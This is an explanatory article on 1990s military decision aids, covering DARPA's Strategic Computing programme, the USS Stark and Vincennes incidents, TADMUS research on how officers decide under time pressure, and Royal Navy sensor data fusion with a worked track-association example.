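# Military decision aids of the 1990s: how they helped commanders under time pressure, and how far they could be relied on

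## What a military decision aid was, and why the armed forces wanted one

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives a person information, assessments or recommendations for a decision the person still makes. Many sources call it a decision support system. A homing missile that selects its own target is not a decision aid, because it leaves nobody a decision to make. The distinction is a little unclear, since designers sometimes let an aid carry out a routine action by itself if the user had agreed to it beforehand. In the late 1980s and the 1990s armed forces, chiefly those of the United States, built such aids for fighter pilots, helicopter crews, warship captains and headquarters staffs. Some of these people had days to decide, but many had minutes, and a captain watching an aircraft approach might have seconds.

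### Tracks, awareness and rules

Most of these systems work with tracks, also called contacts. A track is the system's record of one detected aircraft, ship or other object as it moves. It gives the object's position, course and speed, and whatever is known about its identity. Operators of SAGE, the American air defence network of the 1950s, already worked with tracks. They could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and call up its identification, speed and direction, according to a history in the defence journal War on the Rocks.

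A warship has several radars, receivers that pick up other vessels' transmissions, and radio reports from neighbouring ships, so a single aircraft may be reported three or four times. Data fusion means combining those reports into one record for each object. If the system keeps two records for one aircraft, the crew sees an aircraft that isn't there, and if it merges two aircraft into one record, the crew misses one.

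Even when a display is correct, the person using it has to form a correct mental picture of the situation. Researchers call this mental picture situation awareness, and most came to use the definition of the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what is likely to happen next. An operator who notices that an aircraft is descending has reached the first level. Recognising that the descent fits an attack, or a landing at a nearby airport, is the second, and working out that the aircraft will be overhead in two minutes is the third.

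Many of the aids that went beyond display were expert systems, programs that reason with rules and facts collected from human specialists. The stored rules, facts and typical cases make up the knowledge base. A rule for identifying aircraft might run:

*IF the track is inside a civil air corridor AND it is climbing steadily AND it transmits a civilian identification code, THEN treat it as a probable airliner.*

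When all three conditions hold, the program "fires" the rule and adds the conclusion to its facts. That conclusion may then satisfy a condition in another rule, such as one that recommends a radio warning to any probable airliner coming too close. A long chain of these steps can produce advice that looks like an expert's. *Strategic Computing* (1983), from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), claimed two advantages for this design over ordinary software. The system could explain its reasoning to the user, and its owners could change the knowledge base quickly when circumstances changed.

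### The demand

The second advantage mattered to DARPA because of a radar failure in a recent war. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same model, and its pilots found that they could approach in a group of four and then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test the fix, and fly it out, which took several days even when they rushed.

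Faster weapons made such delays harder to tolerate. Intercontinental missiles left the defender about half an hour, and short-range missiles of the kind Patriot was designed to destroy left a few minutes. The amount of information also kept growing. Martin (1986) wrote in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for the US Air Force, that the pilot had gone from controlling an airframe to managing complex systems, and that each new sensor and display added to an already serious overload.

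Crews were also shrinking. In a larger aircraft, an electronic warfare officer manages the warning receivers, jammers and decoys, but a single-seat fighter has no room for one. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, described a prototype from the company Advanced Decision Systems that was meant to take over this officer's work, using knowledge gathered from pilots and electronic warfare specialists. The prototype ran only in a simulator at that point.

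Headquarters, by contrast, had growing staffs that still could not keep up. Someone had to notice a problem forming, think of possible responses, weigh them while the outcome was uncertain, turn the chosen one into orders, and watch whether it was working. Existing military networks delivered data for these steps, but DARPA judged that no system directly helped with the thinking, such as generating options or trading one goal off against another.

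DARPA's planners had in mind a war against massed Soviet forces. When the Cold War ended, navies expected to spend more time close to foreign coasts, where shooting quickly was less of a problem than knowing whether to shoot. A captain in mid-ocean can regard most unidentified aircraft with suspicion, but near land the screen also shows airliners, ferries, fishing boats and neutral warships, and an attacker can appear from behind a headland with very little warning. The US Navy had already learned how serious a mistake there could be in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf.

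### Strategic Computing

Much of the technology for the American aids came out of one programme, Strategic Computing, which DARPA launched in 1983. It was to advance computer chips, machine design and artificial intelligence (AI) together, and to prove them in three applications, each with a military customer:

- an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, which would scout ahead of the troops without a crew;
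- the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, a set of cooperating expert systems in the cockpit;
- a battle management system for the Navy, to help the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

The vehicle was a robot, and the other two were decision aids. The planned battle management system would draw a detailed picture of the area, propose what the enemy might intend, rank those guesses by likelihood and give its reasons. It would then generate courses of action and run a fast simulation of each. It would compare the results by the damage to either side and by the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may warn, threaten or attack. Once the commander had chosen, the system would write and distribute the operation plan, compare events with the simulation, and signal when the plan needed revision.

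DARPA estimated that all this would take some 20,000 rules and a computer running ten billion instructions a second. Expert systems of the day averaged about 2,000 rules, and the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. The vehicle's navigation system alone would have to fire 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems fired 50 to 100. Martin tabulated a published catalogue of 179 expert systems and found that more than half were research prototypes, another 30 per cent were demonstrations, and only nine were on sale.

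*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, traces these ambitious promises to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to develop the technology broadly and see which uses became possible. Robert Cooper, the director, did not think Congress would pay for a "technology base", so he had specific weapons and dates written into the plan. Congress was in any case alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, and one senior congressional aide urged DARPA to spend substantially more than it had asked for. The plan budgeted $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years, and about $600 million for the first five. The programme eventually cost just over $1 billion.

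### Early doubts

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who built computers. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started an electronic discussion of nuclear war that grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the centre and a founder of the group, recalled Strategic Computing as an attempt to bring AI into every part of the armed forces. In 1984 Suchman, Severo Ornstein (who had worked on SAGE) and Brian Cantwell Smith published a critique of the programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

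Their central argument was technical, as Finn and DuPont's history of the group, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), shows. The three argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They believed better engineering would not remove this basic limit on reliability, and concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions where an error could be devastating.

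DARPA's planners would have accepted much of this, since their own radar story involved an unanticipated situation. The disagreement was over whether AI would solve the problem or repeat it. DARPA argued that soldiers could correct a knowledge base faster than they could correct a conventional program. But somebody must first notice that a rule is missing, and in combat that may happen too late. Mike McCown, a researcher at one of the Air Force's own laboratories, made a related complaint, which Marsh reprinted. McCown wrote that if an input was not explicitly in the knowledge base, the system could not handle it, however closely it resembled something that was. Specialists would have to update the rules indefinitely. The critics seem to have had the stronger argument on this point.

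Their conclusion applies less well to decision aids than to automatic weapons, because a person using an aid can still reject bad advice. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person still has the time and evidence to check the advice, and is still in the habit of doing so. Robert McArthur, a consultant whose firm built expert systems, warned in the mid-1980s that users would expect the machine to think for them and would lose their own expertise.

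The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, the report of a Pentagon advisory task force, endorsed DARPA's three applications and suggested more, including logistics and electronic warfare. Two members of the task force objected on other grounds. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped develop SAGE, doubted that AI was ready for any of these uses. Everett thought the services needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than they needed computing power. Brooks feared that a generation of gifted young scientists would waste their efforts on problems nobody could yet solve, and preferred to back small, powerful computers of the kind the market was already producing. Roland and Shiman credit Brooks with foreseeing a path that Strategic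 Computing missed.

### The end of the programme and the argument over it

Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and budget cuts followed within months. Their successors repeatedly changed the management scheme, and by the end of the decade DARPA had shifted its effort from machine intelligence to computing speed. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and hardly anyone noticed.

The programme failed to meet the goals of its 1983 plan. The land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate were both cancelled. Everything else depended on a general-purpose expert system that engineers could adapt to any task, but this was never produced, and computer vision fell well short of its goals. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, concludes that the programme over-promised and under-delivered, and that its useful results were small for a programme that cost a billion dollars.

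The case for Strategic Computing rests on those fragments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their targets. The naval work split into several projects, and the one for the Pacific Fleet did what its sponsors had hoped. The Good Science Project recounts that engineers set up a test room beside the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same live data that the staff received, while keeping it isolated from real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987 the system could do some fifteen-hour planning tasks in as little as 90 minutes. That figure doesn't measure whether the plans were any better, but the Navy did put the system to work. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing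 had spent on AI. They report it only as something people say, so it is much weaker evidence than an audit would be.

In "Computer technology", a review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure. It mixed research with development, its goals shifted as researchers learned more, and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. His argument is fair to the research but less persuasive for the applications, which DARPA had promoted to Congress with specific dates. The applications' results also suggest that time pressure may have mattered. The planning aids that succeeded served staffs with hours or days to spare, whereas the aid for pilots, which had to keep pace with air combat, never entered service.

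### What counted as AI

Martin defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers for tasks that would normally require human reasoning and perception. That definition covered rule-based reasoning, automated planning (searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and plan recognition (inferring from people's actions what they are trying to do). The Pilot's Associate used all three. DART was an automated planning tool, and the Royal Navy's data fusion trial relied on rules. By contrast, the US Navy's TADMUS aid was mainly a display, designed around the way experienced officers judge a threat, and DARPA's battlefield awareness programmes were largely networks for distributing maps, images and reports. Many of the rule-based programs that were called AI in 1990 would now count as ordinary software.

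| Programme | Sponsor | Years | User | Decision aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Command Center Battle Management | DARPA, US Navy | Installed 1985, in use by 1987 | Pacific Fleet headquarters | How to monitor and employ the fleet's ships |
| Carrier Battle Group Battle Management | DARPA, US Navy | At sea from 1986 | Commanders aboard ship | How to plan and carry out the ship's operations |
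| Pilot's Associate | DARPA, US Air Force | 1986 to about 1991 | Fighter pilots | How to respond to threats, faults and changes of mission |
| DART | DARPA | In use by 1991 | Military transport planners | How to move troops and equipment |
| Data fusion trial | UK Ministry of Defence | 1990s | Warship's combat information center, where the captain's team works | Which sensor reports belong to the same object |
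| TADMUS | US Navy | 1990s | Warship captain and team | Whether an approaching aircraft is a threat |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | US Army | 1990s | Attack helicopter crews | What to look at and do next |
| Battlefield awareness programmes | DARPA | 1990s | Field commanders and staffs | How to act on a shared picture of the battle |

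## How experienced officers decide in minutes, and where they go wrong

TADMUS, the US Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, grew out of two mistakes in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 officers aboard the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi fighter come within missile range and did not fire on it. In July 1988 officers aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. Both ships' radars tracked the aircraft correctly, but the officers misjudged what each one would do.

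### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The Stark was patrolling international waters, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. An American radar plane had spotted an Iraqi Mirage flying south that evening, and another US warship was relaying its position every few minutes. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry and reconstructed the attack in a report that the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with passages removed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives his inquiry more weight than a parallel one by a House committee because Sharp's team cross-examined all the participants, while the committee interviewed only enlisted personnel.

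At about 20:15 the captain stopped at the combat information center and told the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat when the captain is elsewhere, to keep a close eye on the aircraft. The captain later went to his cabin. The Stark's own radar picked up the Mirage at about 21:01. The tactical action officer assumed it would fly past harmlessly, and the team prepared to record its details for a routine report. When the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait".

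At about 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. Two minutes later it launched the first of two Exocet missiles, and at about that moment the tactical action officer saw the turn on the radar. He ordered radio warnings, sent for the captain and told a junior officer to take over the weapons console. The ship's second-in-command was sitting at that console and had to get up. The missiles hit at about 21:09, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*).

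The crew never fired a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have defended it before the first hit. Navy briefers had warned the ship that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, though a deliberate one on an American ship was unlikely. The tactical action officer's team also knew that a Mirage could launch an Exocet from about 38 miles. They seem to have treated the aircraft as a familiar case, an Iraqi pilot hunting other countries' ships, and to have stopped checking.

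### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to establish what happened in each of the next seven minutes.

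| Time (GMT) | The airliner | The Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off for Dubai, 47 nautical miles from the ship | Radar detects it |
| 06:49 | Keeps closing on a steady bearing | Crew begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | About 40 miles away | Crew members hear a report of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Captain tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
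| 06:52 | Passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away | Captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit it |

All 290 people aboard died. The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. Military and civil aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

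In the last half-minute before the captain's decision, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who monitored the air picture, called out that the aircraft was descending. He feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors, so he had been interrupting on the internal circuit whenever he could, and by the end he was shouting. The tapes show that the airliner had been climbing since take-off. Three others in the room supported his report, though perhaps not independently of him. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give the number as five, each at a separate display.

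The displays made this mistake easier to make. The four large screens in front of the captain could show a track's position, course and speed, but not its live altitude. A console gave the altitude as a number without earlier values, so an operator had to remember the previous figure and subtract to tell a climb from a descent. Even so, the number was rising both on the petty officer's console and in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser. The adviser passed the report on without looking, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them".

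Accounts of the time available differ because they count from different moments. The ship's radar detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire, and the captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before it. Hutchins and colleagues say the team had three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the captain really had less than one minute to decide.

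Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators thought that stress and fixation on a single task might have contributed heavily, and that crew members might have unknowingly distorted the data. Fogarty had called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories did not match the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure of the story rejects facts that do not fit it. Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored every warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted Fogarty's findings with Crowe's initial public statement that the aircraft was diving. The Los Angeles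 Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised to modify the displays.

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to make clear that a captain need not wait for the other side to shoot first. The change made another loss like the Stark's less likely, but it probably also made a mistake like the Vincennes's more likely. Making captains more or less ready to fire trades one kind of mistake for the other, and only better judgement of what the aircraft is doing can reduce both.

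### Choosing from a list

In classical decision theory, a decision is a choice from a list of options. The decision maker writes down the options and the criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and rates every option on every criterion. An option's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose that a captain can fire now or wait, and cares about the safety of the ship (weight 0.6) and of innocent people (weight 0.4). With invented ratings out of 10, the scores come out like this:

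| Option and true situation | Safety of the ship | Safety of the innocent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at an attacker | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Wait for an attacker | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Fire at an airliner | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Wait for an airliner | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |

The captain does not know whether the aircraft is attacking, so the theory weights the scores by probability. If p is the probability of an attack, firing is worth 9.4p + 5.4(1 − p) and waiting is worth 5.8p + 9.4(1 − p). Firing is better once p passes about 53 per cent. If the captain gives the two criteria equal weight, the threshold rises to about 63 per cent.

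A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but the answer depends on weights that few captains will have settled in advance, and above all on p. The Stark's officers put p far too low, and the Vincennes's officers far too high. A tool for comparing options would have helped neither group, because it would have started from their wrong estimates.

### Recognising the situation

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collected work by researchers who thought the classical account described few real decisions. They called their approach naturalistic because they studied experienced firefighters, doctors, pilots and military staffs doing their ordinary jobs. In the opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argued that earlier research had concentrated on the moment when somebody chooses from a fixed set of alternatives, and had neglected everything around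 that moment.

One of their examples is a fire commander who finds a laundry chute alight in the basement of an apartment building and sends crews to the first and second floors to attack the fire from above. The commander then sees smoke coming from the eaves and concludes that the fire has climbed the chute to the fourth floor and run along the corridor. The commander calls for another unit and switches the crews to searching for residents. The commander never draws up a list of options, but changes the order because the smoke has changed their understanding of the fire.

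The psychologist Gary Klein's model of such cases is the recognition-primed decision. The expert recognises the situation as one of a familiar type, and the recognition brings four things to mind:

- goals that make sense in this type of situation;
- cues to watch;
- expectations of what should happen next;
- an action that has worked before.

In the simplest case the expert just acts. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems, then adjusts it, or drops it and moves on to the next most typical response. The expert considers options one at a time. Klein found that experienced people make up to 90 per cent of their decisions without considering an alternative.

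Hutchins and colleagues, who worked on TADMUS, took two ways of assessing a situation from this research. The more common is feature matching, in which an officer compares what the sensors report with remembered types of contact. This works well when the types have distinct features, but near a coast the features often overlap. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat. Flight 655 was between those altitudes for its last two minutes. Speed is also ambiguous, since a low aircraft that slows down may be lining up a target or may be slowing for an innocent reason. A full judgement draws on about a dozen such variables, and no two or three of them are enough to make it.

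When the features don't match any familiar type, or contradict each other, people turn to story generation. They construct a sequence of causes and intentions that would explain the facts, then choose the action that suits the story. The idea came from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, who make sense of a trial by arranging the evidence into a narrative. In their theory, people accept a story more readily if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no equally good rival. They are also more confident in their decision when the story closely fits one of the available choices.

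A practice scenario for TADMUS shows why an officer might need a story. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes an aircraft that comes out from behind Iran's mountains on an erratic course and does not answer challenges. The ship intercepts a distress call in which the pilot claims to be an Iraqi escaping internment in Iran. At 32 miles the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is heading for an American ship. Both a frightened defector and an attacker with a cover story would behave this way.

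The weakness of story generation is that officers can fit almost any fact into a good story. Radio silence is consistent with an attacker, but also with an airline crew listening to another frequency. "Scenario fulfillment" aboard the Vincennes looks like the same process taken too far, with the story changing what people believed they were reading.

### Fourteen real incidents

Klein's model came from several occupations, so the Navy needed to know whether it held for warship officers. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller analysed 14 actual incidents involving command-level officers in the combat information centers of Aegis cruisers, the same class as the Vincennes. Hutchins and colleagues report that the incidents contained 183 decisions, 103 of them assessments of the situation and 80 choices of action.

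The officers reached about 87 per cent of the assessments by feature matching and about 13 per cent by story generation. They chose about 95 per cent of their actions by recognition and only about 5 per cent by comparing several options. Published accounts of the study differ by a percentage point. Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to end the incident. Another 24 put the ship in a better tactical position, 22 managed resources and 14 gathered more information. Illuminating an aircraft with fire-control radar, for example, can show an officer how the pilot reacts.

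These figures support Klein's account of what officers usually do, but they rest on analysts' coding of a small number of incidents and don't measure whether the decisions were right. The rarer methods may also be disproportionately important. They made up 13 per cent of the 103 assessments, or about 13, which is nearly one for each incident, and those may well have been the hard ones.

TADMUS researchers concluded that decision aids should concentrate on helping officers work out what was happening. More of the officers' decisions were about this than about what to do, and once they understood the situation, they usually knew how to respond. Earlier aids had mostly generated and compared options.

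### The baseline experiment

Before building such an aid, the researchers measured how officers performed without one, in a laboratory with six linked consoles that imitated those of an Aegis cruiser. Ten teams each played three scenarios in pilot sessions while a naval expert recorded their errors. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) lists 147 errors, although its printed total is 148. That is about five errors for every scenario a team played.

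| Error in the pilot sessions | Count |
|---|---|
| Lost the tactical picture | 33 |
| Did not act on a message within the team | 21 |
| Slow to detect and respond to a contact | 15 |
| Slow to take a contact under close control | 12 |
| Did not inform higher authority | 11 |
| Did not use decoys or other electronic defences | 11 |
| Slow to issue standard warnings | 10 |
| Did not respond as the rules of engagement required | 9 |
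| Did not clear clutter from the display | 7 |
| Did not verify a reported track | 6 |
| Did not use reported sensor information | 5 |
| Did not act on an intelligence message | 3 |
| Issued warnings too early | 2 |
| Issued the wrong level of warning | 2 |

Most of the errors were actions that teams took late or not at all. Officers warned too early only twice. More than half of the 33 losses of the picture happened in a single scenario, so the difficulty of the situation mattered a good deal. Some teams also confused tracks. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one the team had declared hostile, including when they ordered action against the hostile aircraft.

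The support staff in these pilot teams varied widely in skill, and a late report from one of them could lead a good captain into a mistake. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore filled the four supporting positions with Navy personnel of their own and tested only the captain and the tactical action officer. Six pairs of experienced officers played four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many more in the background.

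Analysts reviewed recordings of everything the teams said and counted tactically significant errors, meaning those that might cost lives or seriously embarrass the government. The six teams averaged 14 errors each, with a range of nine to 22. The officers carried out only half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Three naval experts agreed closely on the ranking of the error counts (a coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests the measure reflected more than one analyst's opinion.

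Again, most errors were omissions. In one case two aircraft came inside the limit set by the rules of engagement and the team did nothing. Some officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, and some reported that an aircraft was turning away when it was still approaching. Some dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point, although it could still hit them with a missile. Twice a team fired on an aircraft without first taking the required steps. Both aircraft were Mirages, the type that had attacked the Stark, and the analysts objected more to the missing steps than to the decision to shoot.

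Hutchins and colleagues blame most of this on the limits of memory and attention. An officer may look at three or four contacts within a minute. To notice that one is descending, the officer must remember that it was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and compare that with its current 10,000, while also remembering similar figures for the others and which warnings each has received. This explains the omissions well but the Vincennes less well, because the crew had the correct altitude in front of them and still believed that the climbing aircraft was descending.

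### How much stress explains

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994), which reports one of the programme's own experiments, found much weaker evidence that stress is the problem than the programme's name suggests. The Vincennes inquiry had also pointed to stress, and five psychologists had told Congress that intense stress and complex technology had produced "predictable failings of human judgment". In the experiment, six teams of five students at the Naval Postgraduate School played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario. Some teams then learned to watch for overloaded colleagues, offer help and pass on information without being asked. Two teams also had their tactical action officer sum up the situation for everyone at intervals, and two had no special training. All the teams then played two more scenarios.

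The training made a significant difference to performance, while the level of stress had no conclusive effect. Green's result suggests that the way a team shares its work can matter at least as much as stress. It doesn't rule out stress as a cause of the Vincennes incident, because an experiment with only six teams could easily have missed a real effect, and a busy simulator is less stressful than combat.

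The Vincennes record offers some support for this. A 1992 thesis, kept with the official papers in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, explains the incident through organisation and context, where other studies had concentrated on stress. Crist had made the related point that the captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one to coordinate the air picture. The arrangement seemed sensible, but it removed a check on what the petty officers reported.

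### Whether to copy the experts

TADMUS researchers set out to build an aid that would process information as experts do, expecting officers to make fewer errors with it. But such an aid could also reproduce experts' mistakes. The Stark's tactical action officer thought he recognised a routine flight, and the Vincennes's crew thought they recognised an attack. Both decided in the way Klein's model describes, and both were wrong. An aid that sped up this kind of recognition might only have led them to the same mistakes sooner.

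The early plans for the experiments did little to meet this objection. Riffenburgh wanted experienced officers to go through the scenarios first, stop at each decision and agree on how many points each answer was worth. The best reading of a situation might earn 10 points and a dangerous one minus 20, and other teams would then receive a percentage of the best possible score. Riffenburgh wrote that the aim was to find out which decisions were typical of trained officers, not which were "right". On such a scale, a mistake that most officers share counts as good performance. The baseline experiment used a firmer standard, the rules of engagement, and found that experienced officers did half of what they should have done under those rules.

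Hutchins and Duffy (1993), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, planned to test whether officers showed the biases that psychologists had found in other people. They named confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a possible cause of the Vincennes error. Marvin Cohen, in the volume by Klein and colleagues, proposed that an aid should support a better version of the strategy its users already prefer.

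Cohen's proposal seems the right answer to the objection, though it is harder to follow than it sounds. If the display shows an aircraft's recent altitudes as a line, the officer doesn't have to remember them and can judge the situation in the usual way. But an officer who is already certain may misread the line too, so the aid also has to present the evidence against the officer's first assessment, when the officer has the least time to look at it.

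## Combining sensor reports into one picture: the Royal Navy's data fusion trial

Before an officer can recognise an approaching aircraft as an attacker or an airliner, somebody has to combine raw sensor reports into a track. Miles (1998), in *Open Combat Systems*, recalled that software on older warships mainly stored, displayed and passed on these reports, while the crew did most of the work of combining them. Commander Raby (1989), in *Weapons and Sensors*, wrote that a British warship's sensors supplied far more information than the captain's team could absorb or remember. He wanted more effort to go into command software, partly to prevent another incident like the shooting down of the Iranian airliner.

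Sensor reports often conflict, and Raby saw two ways to settle the conflicts, by programmed rules or by an operator's decision. The rules might not suit the situation, and the operator might make a mistake through stress or a lack of training or information. Either failure could lead the ship to misclassify a friendly or neutral contact and destroy it. The Royal Navy's trial system combined the two methods, using rules to propose an answer that the operator could overrule.

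### From reports to a track

Each source supplies a different part of the picture. Radar measures an object's bearing and range but gives little idea of what it is. Electronic listening equipment picks up the object's radar transmissions and compares them with a library of known transmitters. It can therefore suggest the object's type, but it usually gives a bearing but no range. Data links bring in tracks from other ships. A lookout may recognise an aircraft at once, but only when it is close, and somebody must enter the sighting before the computer can use it.

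A fusion system handles these reports in four steps:

1. It converts them to a common time and a common set of coordinates.
2. It works out which reports belong to the same object. This step is called association, or correlation.
3. It combines the associated reports into one estimate of position, course and speed.
4. It proposes an identity.

The cycle repeats as new reports arrive. The first step is important. Garner and Assenmacher (1997), in *Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment*, listed a common time base and spatial reference among the basic requirements for fusion in combat aircraft. They also wanted each source to carry a confidence level based on its reliability.

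### A worked example

Suppose that a ship has three reports, with invented figures:

| Source | Bearing | Range (nautical miles) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radar | 40° | 30.0 | 0.6° and 0.3 miles |
| Second radar, 15 seconds earlier | 41° | 32.4 | 0.8° and 0.4 miles |
| Listening receiver | 42° | None | 2° |

The aircraft is flying towards the ship at 480 knots, so it covers two miles in 15 seconds. The system therefore moves the second radar's report forward to 30.4 miles. The two reports now differ by 0.4 miles and 1°.

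To decide whether this is one aircraft, the system compares each difference with the combined error of the two radars. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.5 miles and 1°. The system divides each difference by its combined error, squares the results and adds them:

(0.4 ÷ 0.5)² + (1 ÷ 1)² = 1.64

If the errors follow a bell curve, two reports of the same aircraft will produce a total above 9.2 only about one time in a hundred. The system uses 9.2 as its limit, so it merges these reports. If it had skipped the time correction, the range difference would have been 2.4 miles and the total about 24, and the crew would have seen two aircraft instead of one.

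The system then averages the two positions, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. Here the weights are 64 and 36 per cent, and the result is a bearing of 40.4° and a range of 30.1 miles. The typical error in range falls to 0.24 miles, lower than for either radar alone.

The receiver's bearing is 1.6° from this track, well within the receiver's error, so the system attaches the transmission to the track. The transmission matches a fighter's radar in the library, so the system proposes "fighter".

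But suppose the aircraft is an airliner, and a fighter is flying 20 miles behind it on a bearing of 43°. Neither radar has picked up the fighter yet. The receiver cannot measure range, so the system attaches the fighter's signal to the only track nearby. It then identifies the airliner as a fighter and leaves the real fighter out of the picture. An operator aboard the Vincennes probably made a similar mistake by linking a stray transponder code to the wrong aircraft.

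Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because a higher limit produces fewer duplicate tracks but is more likely to merge two aircraft flying close together into one track. A lower limit has the opposite effect.

Designers also choose how early to combine the data. A ship can fuse finished tracks or individual radar detections, called plots. Fusing plots preserves more detail but requires the ship to handle much more data. Navies are still working on plot fusion. Dutch and French frigates tested an experimental system for exchanging and fusing plots at sea in May 2025, according to Naval News' *Plot Level Data Exchange and Fusion tested by Dutch and French Frigates* (2025).

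### The demonstrator

The Admiralty Research Establishment at Portsdown, the Royal Navy's research laboratory, built data fusion prototypes ashore and then a version to test at sea, the Data Fusion Technology Demonstrator System (DFTDS). Logica's *SANDERLING Final Report* (1990), a study that planned the next stage of the establishment's research, described data fusion as the first of four functions in naval command. The others were assessing the situation, allocating weapons and other resources, and planning. Logica estimated that about 100 track reports a second would enter the fusion system and about one significant change a second would come out. Much of the attraction was that a team can follow one change a second more easily than a hundred reports.

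Harrison and Moulding (1991) explained in *Data fusion on the Rekursiv object-oriented architecture* that the establishment's sea-going system stored its rules in separate modules called knowledge sources. The modules worked on a shared area of memory called a blackboard. In this kind of design, one module might post a possible match between two radar tracks, and another might use it to suggest what the object was. Engineers can add or change a module without rewriting the rest. Speed was a concern, and Harrison and Moulding investigated whether a different type of computer would run the rules faster.

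For each track the DFTDS proposed two identities. The "standard identity" described its allegiance, such as hostile or unknown, and the "platform identity" described its type. The system expressed its doubts about the standard identity as penalty points against each possibility, and presumably preferred the one with the fewest. Here is how such a score might look for the aircraft in the worked example, again with invented figures:

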